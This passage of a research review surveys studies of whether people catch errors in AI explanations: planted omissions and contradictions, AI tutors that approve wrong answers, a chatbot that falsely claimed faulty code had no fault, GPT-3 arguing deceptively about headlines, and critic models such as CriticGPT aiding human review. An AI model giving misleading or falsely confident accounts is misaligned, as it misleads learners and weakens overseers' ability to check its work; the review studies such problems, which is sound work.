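Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system were closely correlated (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People who flagged an error tended to rate both lower, with correlations of −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust. Park and colleagues conclude that trust depends mainly on whether people like the verdict and much less on the quality of the reasoning.

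That may be right, but the negative correlations are partly good news. Among people who read a flawed chain, those who flagged an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99 and those who missed it gave 3.12, compared with 3.23 for clean chains. So people marked the system down for errors they saw, while errors they missed barely lowered its rating. The order of the questions may have widened the gap, because someone who has just reported an error might feel obliged to give a low trust rating.

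Park and colleagues counted how often someone missed an error and also gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust. In their main results, this was most common for omissions, at 27.5%, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. An appendix gives 35% to 42% for omissions using the same definition, so the exact figure is unclear, but omissions have clearly the highest rate in both.

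The researchers also varied the tone of the chains. Some used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", others used "might" and "perhaps", and the rest were neutral. People flagged 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone.

Park and colleagues report that people detected fewer errors when the wording was confident, but their detection rates seem to include chains without errors. The rates average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of chain and well below the 58% average for the three flawed kinds. Part of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms. The effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording did lead people to miss some real errors. These rates don't show how much of the change was in people's ability to tell flawed chains from sound ones (sensitivity)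 and how much was in their willingness to report an error (criterion).

### Are omissions also the most common error?

An error that people rarely catch matters more if models often make it. Park and colleagues collected explanations of 200 situations from six models and had GPT-5.2 label the errors. Omissions were the most common type for every model, at roughly 56% to 68%. The researchers call this pattern, in which a common error is rarely caught, a "prevalence-detectability gap".

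The ranking is more believable than the percentages. The paper describes the percentages as shares of all the chains, but they may be shares of the errors instead, because a follow-up test found an error of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's own chains. The labeling method also flagged errors in 20% of chains that human annotators had confirmed were clean, a false-alarm rate only slightly below that 23%. However, two annotators reviewed a sample of the labels on real chains and agreed with 92%.

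AI judges had the same trouble with omissions as people did. When asked only a general question about errors, a judge caught 31% of the omissions and flagged 20% of the clean chains. When given definitions of the three error types, it caught 79% without flagging more clean chains, and d' rose from about 0.3 to 1.6. Much of the difficulty for these models was therefore in knowing what counted as an error. When also told to look for missing premises, the judge caught 90% of the omissions but flagged half the clean chains, and d' fell to 1.3.

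### Wrong answers that readers cannot check

People using an AI often want to know whether its answer is right, and they may read its reasoning only for clues. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* without planting errors. They used right and wrong answers that DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, had given to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who knew some mathematics and science but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

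Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
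|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Summary of the chain | 66% | 51% | 0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Full chain of thought | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

*Acceptance rates in Palod and colleagues' experiment, with d' calculated from them.*

In a study by Palod and colleagues, the full chain of thought raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change their acceptance of wrong ones. Its d', a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was about the same as for the two-sided explanation, though readers of the two-sided explanation were less inclined to accept answers in general. The researchers conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.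 Their figures don't support this conclusion for the full chain of thought.

The authors also say that chains of thought increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was lower with the full chain (42%) than with no explanation (47%). None of these differences is reliable, because each d' has a standard error of about 0.18, and chance could explain even the largest gap in the table. The experiment does show that every group did badly, since even the best-performing groups accepted about half of the wrong answers.

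A chain that seems helpful may also make people less careful. When participants said that the full chain helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said that it didn't help, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The study measured whether people detected wrong answers but didn't ask them to find a wrong step, so a participant could have rejected an answer because the chain was hard to follow, without finding a mistake in it.

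### Contradictions as a warning sign

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found contradictions that nobody had planted in ChatGPT's explanations. They asked it to justify both the right and the wrong answers to 12 obscure factual questions. Three of the 12 justifications for wrong answers contained facts that refuted the answer. One was for the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half.

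The researchers showed these responses to 308 people, who then gave their own answers. People agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. If nothing else differed, the contradiction stopped about one reader in seven from agreeing with the wrong answer. People agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation about 73% of the time, so the contradictions did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation.

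Kim and colleagues mostly inferred from these answers whether people had noticed the contradictions. They didn't ask people whether each explanation was consistent, though 19 participants wrote afterwards that they had disagreed with the AI because its responses were contradictory. Some of the others may have noticed the conflict and still decided the answer was right. The comparison also depends on only three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those less plausible to begin with.

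An explanation that contradicts nothing can still be logically invalid, meaning that its conclusion doesn't follow from its reasons. For example, it may be true that many cyclists use a city's roads, but it doesn't follow that the city must have banned bicycles. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether invalid arguments persuade people less than valid ones.

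The researchers had GPT-3, an older language model, argue that true news headlines were false and that false ones were true. They then sorted the arguments by whether the conclusion would follow if the reasons were true. In the headline experiment, 589 people rated how true each headline seemed, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the AI's verdict. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an argument for it.

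People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the misleading argument was invalid than when it was valid. Danry and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the missing connection. For true headlines, which the AI argued were false, validity made no significant difference. If anything, belief was 0.31 points lower with invalid arguments, whereas we would expect it to be higher if readers were discounting bad logic.

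This is weak evidence that people notice invalid reasoning. The researchers inferred that people noticed it entirely from changes in their beliefs, and the experiment used only 28 headlines. Each person rated 20 of them, but the analysis treated all the ratings as independent, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

In a smaller study, readers could catch the flaw only by remembering what information the AI had. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, told people that an AI had predicted whether songs came first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, using only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. Of the 80 participants, 40 also saw explanations that ChatGPT had invented. Some praised the singer's emotional delivery or the upbeat tempo, which an AI with no access to the music couldn't have known about.

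None of the participants remarked on this. However, only 23 people answered the questions about the explanations, and they were asked what the AI had based its answers on and how plausible the explanations were, not whether anything was impossible. People who saw the explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI than those who didn't, but fewer of them ever switched to its prediction (7 compared with 10). Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, so this mismatch between stated trust and behavior may be due to chance.

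### What a wrong explanation does to people who follow it

A reader might get the right answer from an AI and still learn the wrong reason for it. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't be Fooled* with 160 people who were learning to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Participants classified 12 buildings, with or without help from an AI whose advice was always correct, and then six more on their own. For one group, the explanation described features of a different style from the one the AI had named, so it might call a building Art Nouveau but point to features typical of Art Deco.

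| Help with the first 12 buildings | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

*Accuracy in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.*

Spitzer and colleagues call the harm a "misinformation effect", after the finding that false information can distort eyewitnesses' memories. On the final six buildings, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 9 points (about half a building) lower than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (corrected p = 0.085). People who had seen wrong explanations scored only 2 points lower than those who had received advice alone, and 12 points higher than those who had received no help. So the experiment gives some evidence that a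 wrong explanation is worse than a correct one, but little evidence that it is worse than no explanation.

Signs of harm were clearer in people's written descriptions of the three styles, which an AI judge scored for accuracy. The wrong-explanation group averaged 54.6% and the advice-only group 62.4%, a significant difference.

Nobody asked the participants whether they had noticed the mismatch, although they could have checked by opening a description of each style. While they were using the AI, its advice was always right, so they could only get a building wrong by rejecting the advice. People given wrong explanations did this 14% of the time, compared with 7.5% of the time for people given correct ones. Some may have noticed that the explanation didn't fit the advice and believed the explanation, in which case noticing could have made their answers worse.

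A hospital study raises the same problem with much less data. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built a system that recommends insulin doses and explains each one with a feature attribution, which lists factors such as yesterday's blood sugar and how much each raised or lowered the dose. Eight clinicians chose doses that differed from those of a specialist panel by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommendation alone, and 0.89 with the recommendation and its normal explanation.

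In ten cases, He and colleagues kept the genuine recommended doses but shuffled the explanations so that they attached effects to the wrong factors, without telling the clinicians. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled items happened to make medical sense. The clinicians were scored on a combination of their doses' accuracy and their confidence. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the four less experienced clinicians.

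The lower score doesn't establish whether the clinicians noticed that the shuffled explanation was nonsense. A clinician who took it seriously might choose a worse dose, but one who saw that it was nonsense might lose confidence in a good recommendation, which would also lower the score. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the result is best taken as a reason to run a larger test that asks clinicians what they noticed.

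### Which flaws people catch

Readers did best when they could compare the flaw with something in front of them. With a contradiction, they could compare the two conflicting statements, and in Park and colleagues' experiment they could check an invented detail against the image. With an omission, they had nothing to compare. Readers who already know the missing step may also fill it in without realizing, a possibility Park and colleagues raise. Baker's college students repaired the passages they read in much the same way. In the lunchbox example, everyone knows that eating someone's lunch leaves them without it, so it is debatable whether leaving out step 3 is an error.

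Findings differ on how noticeable contradictions are. Readers flagged them more often than any other error in Park and colleagues' experiment, but students found them least often in the 1985 textbook experiment that Baker describes. The length of the textbook passages probably explains some of the difference. Park and colleagues also reversed a claim that the verdict depended on, so their contradictions were hard to ignore.

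Kim and colleagues' result looks even worse, because about 70% of people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. The explanations were under 180 words, so length can't be the reason. However, Park and colleagues asked people whether the reasoning contained an error, while Kim and colleagues asked them to answer a factual question. Two of the three contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study also required readers to work something out or compare figures. To notice the contradiction about Brazil, a reader had to divide one population by the other, or at least see that 213 million is well below two-thirds of 430 million.

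It is also unclear whether knowing the subject protects people from flawed explanations. The less experienced clinicians in the insulin study seemed to suffer more from shuffled explanations. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, however, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a misleading argument for it. The two results may not conflict, because people who rate themselves as knowledgeable don't always know the topic well. Participants also rated their knowledge after reading the AI's argument, so a persuasive argument may have made them feel well informed.

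## Do learners notice when an AI tutor is wrong?

Learners have little subject knowledge to draw on when checking a tutor's explanation. Someone who asks how sales tax works doesn't yet know the fact that would expose the error in step 3 of the jacket explanation. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who was using a chatbot to fix faulty code. After several failed attempts, the chatbot claimed that the code had no fault and that the exercise therefore had no solution. The code did have a fault, but a student who could see it would have had little need for the chatbot's help.

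A learner who doesn't report a tutor's error may have missed it, noticed it and kept quiet, or noticed it only after learning the wrong thing. Studies often record just a report, a rating or a test score, so telling these cases apart takes some work.

### A statistics chatbot with errors built in

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues put a chatbot that taught introductory statistics into an online course like those on Coursera, and programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic being taught. Li described the setup and the main figures in Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

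The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and web search. The researchers asked them to report any problems they noticed in the chatbot's replies, using a button under each one, and offered a small bonus to encourage them.

On average, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. When they encountered errors, they solved 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for a group that encountered none.

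The 15% leaves out anyone who noticed an error but didn't press the button. The accuracy figures put a rough limit on how many such people there could have been. If learners who noticed an error in time did as well as the error-free group, at about 63%, then no more than about 44% (27.5 ÷ 63) can have noticed in time, even if everyone else got the problem wrong. Otherwise accuracy would have been above 27.5%. So some learners may have noticed without reporting it, but probably not most. The 44% could be too low, because learners who know the chatbot is wrong may still not know the right answer.

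Li and colleagues conclude that undetected errors harmed learning and self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do the work. But the published accuracy figures come from problems that people solved while they had access to the chatbot. Part of the drop in accuracy could have come from people copying a wrong method that they would soon have forgotten.

Few people checked the chatbot's replies. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which is a poor rule for a beginner. Others were new to the topic and assumed that the chatbot knew better, so they didn't check. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

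Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors, but women and people with less prior knowledge had larger drops in practice accuracy. One possible reason is that reporting an error requires both noticing it and having some confidence, so a person writing in a second language might see a problem and not report it.

These group differences are less certain than the overall result because the study was a quasi-experiment. What each participant experienced was not fully randomized, so the researchers had to adjust statistically for differences between people.

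### When the tutor approves a wrong answer

*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by an overlapping team, shows how such an adjustment works. It examined a program that graded students' plain-English descriptions of Python code. The researchers could not randomly assign students to have a wrong answer marked right, because they would have had to make those students write a wrong answer.

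The researchers drew a diagram of what might influence what and listed the factors that could affect both the grader's mistakes and the students' learning, such as the question, its place in the sequence, and the student's confidence and grades. They then estimated the effect of a grading mistake with those factors held constant. A difference that nobody measured can still distort the result.

Marking wrong answers as right harmed learning, largely because students didn't notice the mistake. They could have found it, since the screen showed model answers whatever the mark. But many skimmed or skipped the feedback once they saw that they had "passed", and those who read it seemed reluctant to conclude that they had been wrong. Marking right answers as wrong was less consistently harmful. It lowered later performance among students who took part by survey, but not among those who were explaining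 their thinking to an interviewer.

Stronger students caught fewer of the wrong answers that the tutor had marked right than weaker students did, and their later performance fell further. Li and colleagues suggest that the stronger students were more confident in their mistaken answers. Prior knowledge helps learners reject a tutor's claim that contradicts what they know, but it may do harm when the tutor agrees with their own mistake.

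*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a student who noticed such an error too late to object. The student wrote that some code copied a list and removed the non-string items. The code actually removed the strings, but the AI tutor accepted the answer. The student realized this only when the tutor showed model answers, and dismissed the tutor's error as "expected" of an AI. Without the model answers, the student would presumably have kept misunderstanding the code.

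Real AI tutors can often miss learners' mistakes. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) classified 1,170 responses from an AI tutor to children working in Scratch, a visual programming language. The child had made a mistake in 555 cases, and the tutor missed it in 371 of them, or two-thirds. False statements of fact may be much rarer. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors supervising LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, found five factual errors in the 3,617 messages it drafted.

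### Children and a robot's sums

Some children do far better than the statistics learners. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong* (Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, 2024), 77 pupils aged about 7 to 11 at an English primary school judged answers given by a talking robot called Pepper. The researchers put 29 curriculum questions to an older version of ChatGPT and kept its responses, so the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than planted. Eight responses were wrong throughout, four gave the right answer with a wrong explanation, and one gave only some of several possible answers.

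In each session, the robot answered 20 questions and gave faulty responses to half of them. Pupils wrote down their own answer, heard and read the robot's, and rated its correctness on a row of five faces. When the robot was wrong, it apologized at once and read out the correct answer.

The pupils rated 72% of the wrong answers (332 of 460) and 17% of the right ones (130 of 781) as wrong, which gives a d' of about 1.6. They had several advantages over the statistics learners, since they had to judge every answer, the robot was often wrong, and each apology reminded them that it made mistakes. The questions also came from the youngest group's curriculum, so most of the older pupils had probably covered the material.

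Helal and colleagues report that the hit rate rose to 81% when pupils had solved the problem correctly themselves. Prior knowledge looks like a modest help on that comparison, but it looks much more important once false alarms are included:

| ChatGPT's response | Flagged as wrong when the pupil's own answer was right | Flagged as wrong when the pupil's own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 176 of 217 (81%) | 156 of 243 (64%) |
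| Partly right | 32 of 177 (18%) | 71 of 120 (59%) |
| Right | 22 of 533 (4%) | 108 of 248 (44%) |

*Pupils' ratings in Helal and colleagues' experiment.*

Pupils' d' for telling wrong responses from right ones is about 2.6 when they had the right answer themselves and only 0.5 when they didn't. They seem to have mostly compared the robot's answer with their own and objected if the two differed. If so, many of the 156 hits in the right-hand column were not right-reason hits, because a pupil with one wrong answer was rejecting a different wrong answer. Nobody asked the pupils what the mistake was. Harder questions may also have produced both more wrong answers and worse judgments, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

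The middle row matters most for explanations because the partly right responses were mainly right answers with wrong explanations. Pupils who had the right answer themselves flagged only 18% of these responses, though the researchers had asked about the robot's answer, which was usually right. A child who checks only the answer will still accept a bad explanation.

The researchers also found a significant difference between girls and boys, which was almost entirely in false alarms. By their counts, girls and boys flagged nearly equal shares of the wrong answers (72% and 73%), but boys flagged 22% of the right answers, compared with 10% for girls.

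### Children who noticed and gave way

Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Tutors or Peers?*, planted very obvious errors. A small humanoid robot helped 54 Tanzanian pupils, aged almost 13 on average, with difficult exam problems. It also asked them four very easy sums and disagreed with whatever they answered. If a pupil said that 8 + 2 is 10, the robot insisted that the answer was 16 because two eights make 16. In a written test beforehand, 51 of the 54 pupils had solved four similar sums correctly.

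Even so, 13 pupils (24%) replaced at least one right answer with the robot's wrong one. Most pupils said in interviews that they had noticed that the robot was wrong, and some had thought the wrong answers were a test. Those who switched said they suppressed their doubts because the robot had been right about the hard problems. One reasoned that a correction had to mean the answer was wrong, because until then the robot had praised every right answer and corrected only wrong ones.

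The final answers alone would suggest that these pupils had missed the error, but some had noticed it and deferred. Some may also have claimed in hindsight to have known all along. Rutatola and colleagues suggest telling pupils beforehand that the robot can be wrong. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested such a warning in a classroom, but the tutor made no errors for pupils to find.

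The robot posed as a fellow learner for half the Tanzanian pupils and as a teacher for the other half. Pupils changed a right answer to a wrong one almost as often with the teacher (12 of 108 answers) as with the fellow learner (14 of 108). Rutatola and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fellow learner was more persuasive, because 93% of the changes it prompted were from right to wrong, compared with 57% for the teacher.

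Some children may not see a wrong answer as a fault. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some deliberately built one that gave wrong answers and still called it trustworthy because it did what they had built it to do.

The software also secretly replaced some of the chatbot's replies with plausible false ones, but only while a child's instructions to it were unclear. The children who wrote the least clear instructions therefore saw the most errors, which would make it hard to compare how well children detected them.

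### Learning from wrong feedback

An error doesn't always harm learning. *When LLMs Hallucinate*, by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, describes a 2025 randomized trial in which 252 learners worked on 12 mathematics problems. Three groups got feedback that contained errors every time, half the time or never, and a fourth got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always faulty improved significantly more than those who got none, as did learners whose feedback was always accurate.

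Steinbach and colleagues think people in the always-faulty group noticed the errors and so thought harder about the problems. That group did spend more time and feel more confused than the group without feedback. Learners also rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, and learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing faulty feedback.

The explanation is plausible, but the trial can't show that detection caused the gains because it didn't vary detection separately. Feedback with an error can also contain useful material, and the tests before and after used identical questions. Learners whose feedback was faulty half the time showed no significant advantage over those who got no feedback. Perhaps occasional errors are harder to spot than constant ones, which would be a problem for real tutoring, where most of what a tutor says is right.

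### Shorter answers and constant doubt

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to a chatbot for science and mathematics learners, one of which was to shorten its replies. With shorter replies, learners detected more of the errors that involved logical fallacies, but they didn't make more use of other resources. This fits Glenberg and colleagues' finding that readers caught more contradictions in one paragraph than in three. A shorter reply may make it easier to see that a step doesn't follow, but a learner will usually still need a textbook to discover that a well-phrased claim is false.

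The other change was to have the chatbot express uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. This doesn't necessarily mean they got better at detecting errors. If every reply sounds doubtful, learners can't use the doubt to tell which replies are wrong and can only trust all of them less. In signal detection terms, that would change the criterion but not sensitivity.

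Li and colleagues conclude that such a signal needs to be more credible, and that learners who turn away from the chatbot need another way to stay engaged with the material. Turning away can also lead learners to miss correct answers. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT while answering quiz questions. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and then got the answer wrong. This happened more often than students following an incorrect suggestion.

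## What helps people catch errors in an explanation?

Li and colleagues found that shorter chatbot replies helped learners notice logical fallacies, but shortening a reply also removes information. To test whether presentation matters on its own, researchers can keep the reasoning and the planted error the same and change only how they appear on the screen.

### Laying out the steps

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, did this with worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Each of 125 undergraduates saw ten solutions in one of four formats. The plain format was an ordinary chain of thought. The stepwise format showed the text one step at a time, and the program format turned each step into a line of simplified code that the student could play through. The graph format put each quantity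 in a box, with arrows showing which quantities produced which. In a graph of the jacket explanation, the arrow to the tax would start from the original $80 instead of the discounted $60 that a shopper would expect.

The errors came from an existing collection of solutions, each with a known faulty step. The collection covers nine types of error, such as a wrong operation, a missing step or a mistaken unit conversion. Each student saw one solution with each type of error and one correct solution. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it wasn't, named the faulty step.

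| Format | Judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

*Results of Zhou and colleagues' experiment.*

All three interactive formats beat the plain one significantly on both accuracy measures, and didn't differ significantly from each other in overall accuracy. The time savings are much less certain. No pair of formats differed significantly, and the largest gap was 7 seconds when individual times typically varied by about 40. (The paper prints the same test statistic, H = 13.12, for overall accuracy, error location and time. At least two of the three are presumably copying mistakes, so the comparisons between pairs of formats are a better guide.)

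A bigger problem with the overall accuracy figures is that nine of every ten solutions were flawed. A student who called every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. The interactive formats might only have made students more likely to call a solution incorrect, whether or not it was. The rate at which students rejected sound solutions would help settle this, but each student judged only one sound solution. With about 31 students per format, a single wrong rejection changes that rate by about 3 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions, which they worried would tire students.

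The error-location scores are better evidence because a reader who just objects more often still has to find the right step. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. If graph readers had only objected more often and guessed the step, their 12-point advantage in overall accuracy would have come with about a 3-point advantage in locating the error, but the actual advantage was 19 points. The improvement in detection is therefore probably real, though the experiment can't show how much of it came from greater sensitivity to errors and how much from greater readiness to object.

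It is also unclear which part of the design helped. All the interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, summarized its key numbers and gave each quantity its own color, while the plain format did none of this. Students rated these features, but nobody tested them separately. Undergraduates already know grade-school arithmetic, so the result may not extend to readers who are new to a subject.

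### Scoring explanations by whether they expose errors

A reader may catch an error because the explanation makes it visible, or because the reader could have worked out the answer anyway. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that tries to account for this. The score is meant to measure error verifiability, the extent to which an explanation helps someone correctly judge whether the answer is right.

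To calculate the score, researchers first ask a rater to judge an answer without its explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater accepted it. A rater then judges the answers with their explanations, and the researchers work out the share judged correctly in each group. The score, v_bal, is the plain average of the four shares:

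v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

The table shows how this works for grade-school math solutions by Tulu 3.1, a small open model. The last column shows the same solutions after the rewrite described below.

| Group | Answer | Verdict without explanation | Correct with original explanation | Correct with rewritten explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_FP | Wrong | Accepted | 42% | 61% |
| v_TN | Wrong | Rejected | 83% | 80% |
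| v_FN | Right | Rejected | 83% | 86% |
| v_TP | Right | Accepted | 95% | 96% |
| v_bal | | | 0.757 | 0.805 |

*Scores from Zhu and colleagues, averaged over three AI raters.*

A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, because they judge both groups of right answers correctly and both groups of wrong answers incorrectly. A rater who ignores the explanations and repeats their first verdicts also scores 0.5. But a score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the explanations helped. Someone who solves each problem from scratch and gets 80% of their verdicts right in every group would score 0.8 even if the explanations were useless. So the score is most informative when the same raters judge different explanations of the same answers.

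Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a short test of mathematics and English to each judge 16 answers to competition-style problems. Half of the answers came with explanations, and the students could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so the explanations had no clear effect.

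AI raters made all the other judgments. Their agreement with the students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call this high, but it is more often called moderate. Whatever raised the score for AI raters may therefore help people less.

Two kinds of rewriting raised v_bal. For mathematics, a model compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the explanation to point out where the attempts disagreed. For example, if other attempts priced the jacket at $66, the rewrite could mark the step that led to $68 as doubtful. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and added notes to the doubtful ones. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

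Changing only the style did not reliably help. Numbered steps, simpler language and more formal wording all lowered the score on grade-school mathematics for each of the three models tested. Making the explanation sound unsure when the model had low confidence didn't help either, because the models often did not have low confidence when they were wrong.

This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose students did better with a new layout, but a rater that receives plain text can't benefit from colored numbers or a problem placed beside its solution. People may also respond to presentation in ways that AI raters don't. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated comments with faulty logic 1.47 points below sound ones when the comments had no label, but only 0.42 points below when a label said a human had written them. Ratings of sound comments hardly changed, so the label mainly raised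 the ratings of faulty ones. GPT-5.2 rated faulty comments 0.65 to 0.72 points lower than sound ones, whichever of four labels they had.

Error verifiability can also change independently of a model's accuracy. During training, Tulu 3.1's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 56 percentage points while its v_bal changed little. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest v_bal scores. Half of v_bal comes from wrong answers, however rare they are, so making fewer mistakes doesn't raise a model's score if the remaining ones are just as hard to spot.

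Zhu and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences makes wrong answers more fluent and convincing. After that stage of training, the v_FP share for Tulu 3.1 fell from 72% to 60%. The score could also fall because a better model stops making obvious mistakes and leaves only the subtle ones, even if its explanations are no more persuasive. The scores of very accurate models are also imprecise, since a model that gets 95% of 200 questions right gives only ten wrong answers, and those ten determine half the score.

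### Marking the suspect steps

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for showing readers where an error might be in chains of thought with dozens or hundreds of steps. The tool splits the chain into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then searches the web to check factual claims, and translates the reasoning into formal logic to check whether each step follows from its premises.

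The tool shows readers the steps along a line, with suspect steps in red and arcs leading to the later steps that rely on them. Readers can click on a red step to see the evidence against it. One mathematics student checking a 97-step calculation followed the red links back from the final answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

The researchers tested the detector on 13 chains in which annotators had labeled the errors. On average, it found 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty. GPT-5, asked directly with a standard prompt, found fewer of the faulty steps (66%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (43%). The researchers accept the false alarms because a reader can dismiss a bad flag but must search the whole chain for an error the detector missed. Many of the false flags arose because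 the detector misjudged an early step and then flagged later steps that depended on it.

The user evaluation doesn't show whether readers dismiss bad flags. Sixteen people had a guided tour of the tool, used it on two faulty chains, and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. One said that working out the cause of an error still took "a fair amount of reasoning", and another found the links impossible to follow when there were too many.

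These ratings show that people liked the tool and felt it helped, but ratings alone can't rule out an illusion of knowing. The researchers conclude that the tool works better than plain text, but nobody in the evaluation read plain text for comparison, and the paper doesn't report how many errors people found or missed.

### A second AI as critic

An AI can describe what is wrong in a written critique instead of marking steps. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code.

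Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience programming in Python, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did.

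The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, as one would expect from a lower threshold for reporting bugs. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors mainly deleted bad comments and less often added new ones.

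McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Second reviewers without a critique marked down 6% of flawless-rated answers. However, the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, so some of the difference could come from which answers were reviewed rather than from critiques helping reviewers notice more problems.

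In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured how a critic's review affects a developer's own search for flaws. They planted 48 flaws in 12 short programs and had 29 developers review the programs. For each review, the developer worked alone, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that correctly listed every planted flaw.

Developers found a median of 50% of the flaws, whether they worked alone or had ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the flaws on average, so developers who kept those and found half of the rest would have reached about 71%. The flaws ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find, but the developers also commented mostly on the lines it had pointed to, so its help seems to have replaced much of their own searching. It didn't save significant time either, and reviews with AI help took longer on average.

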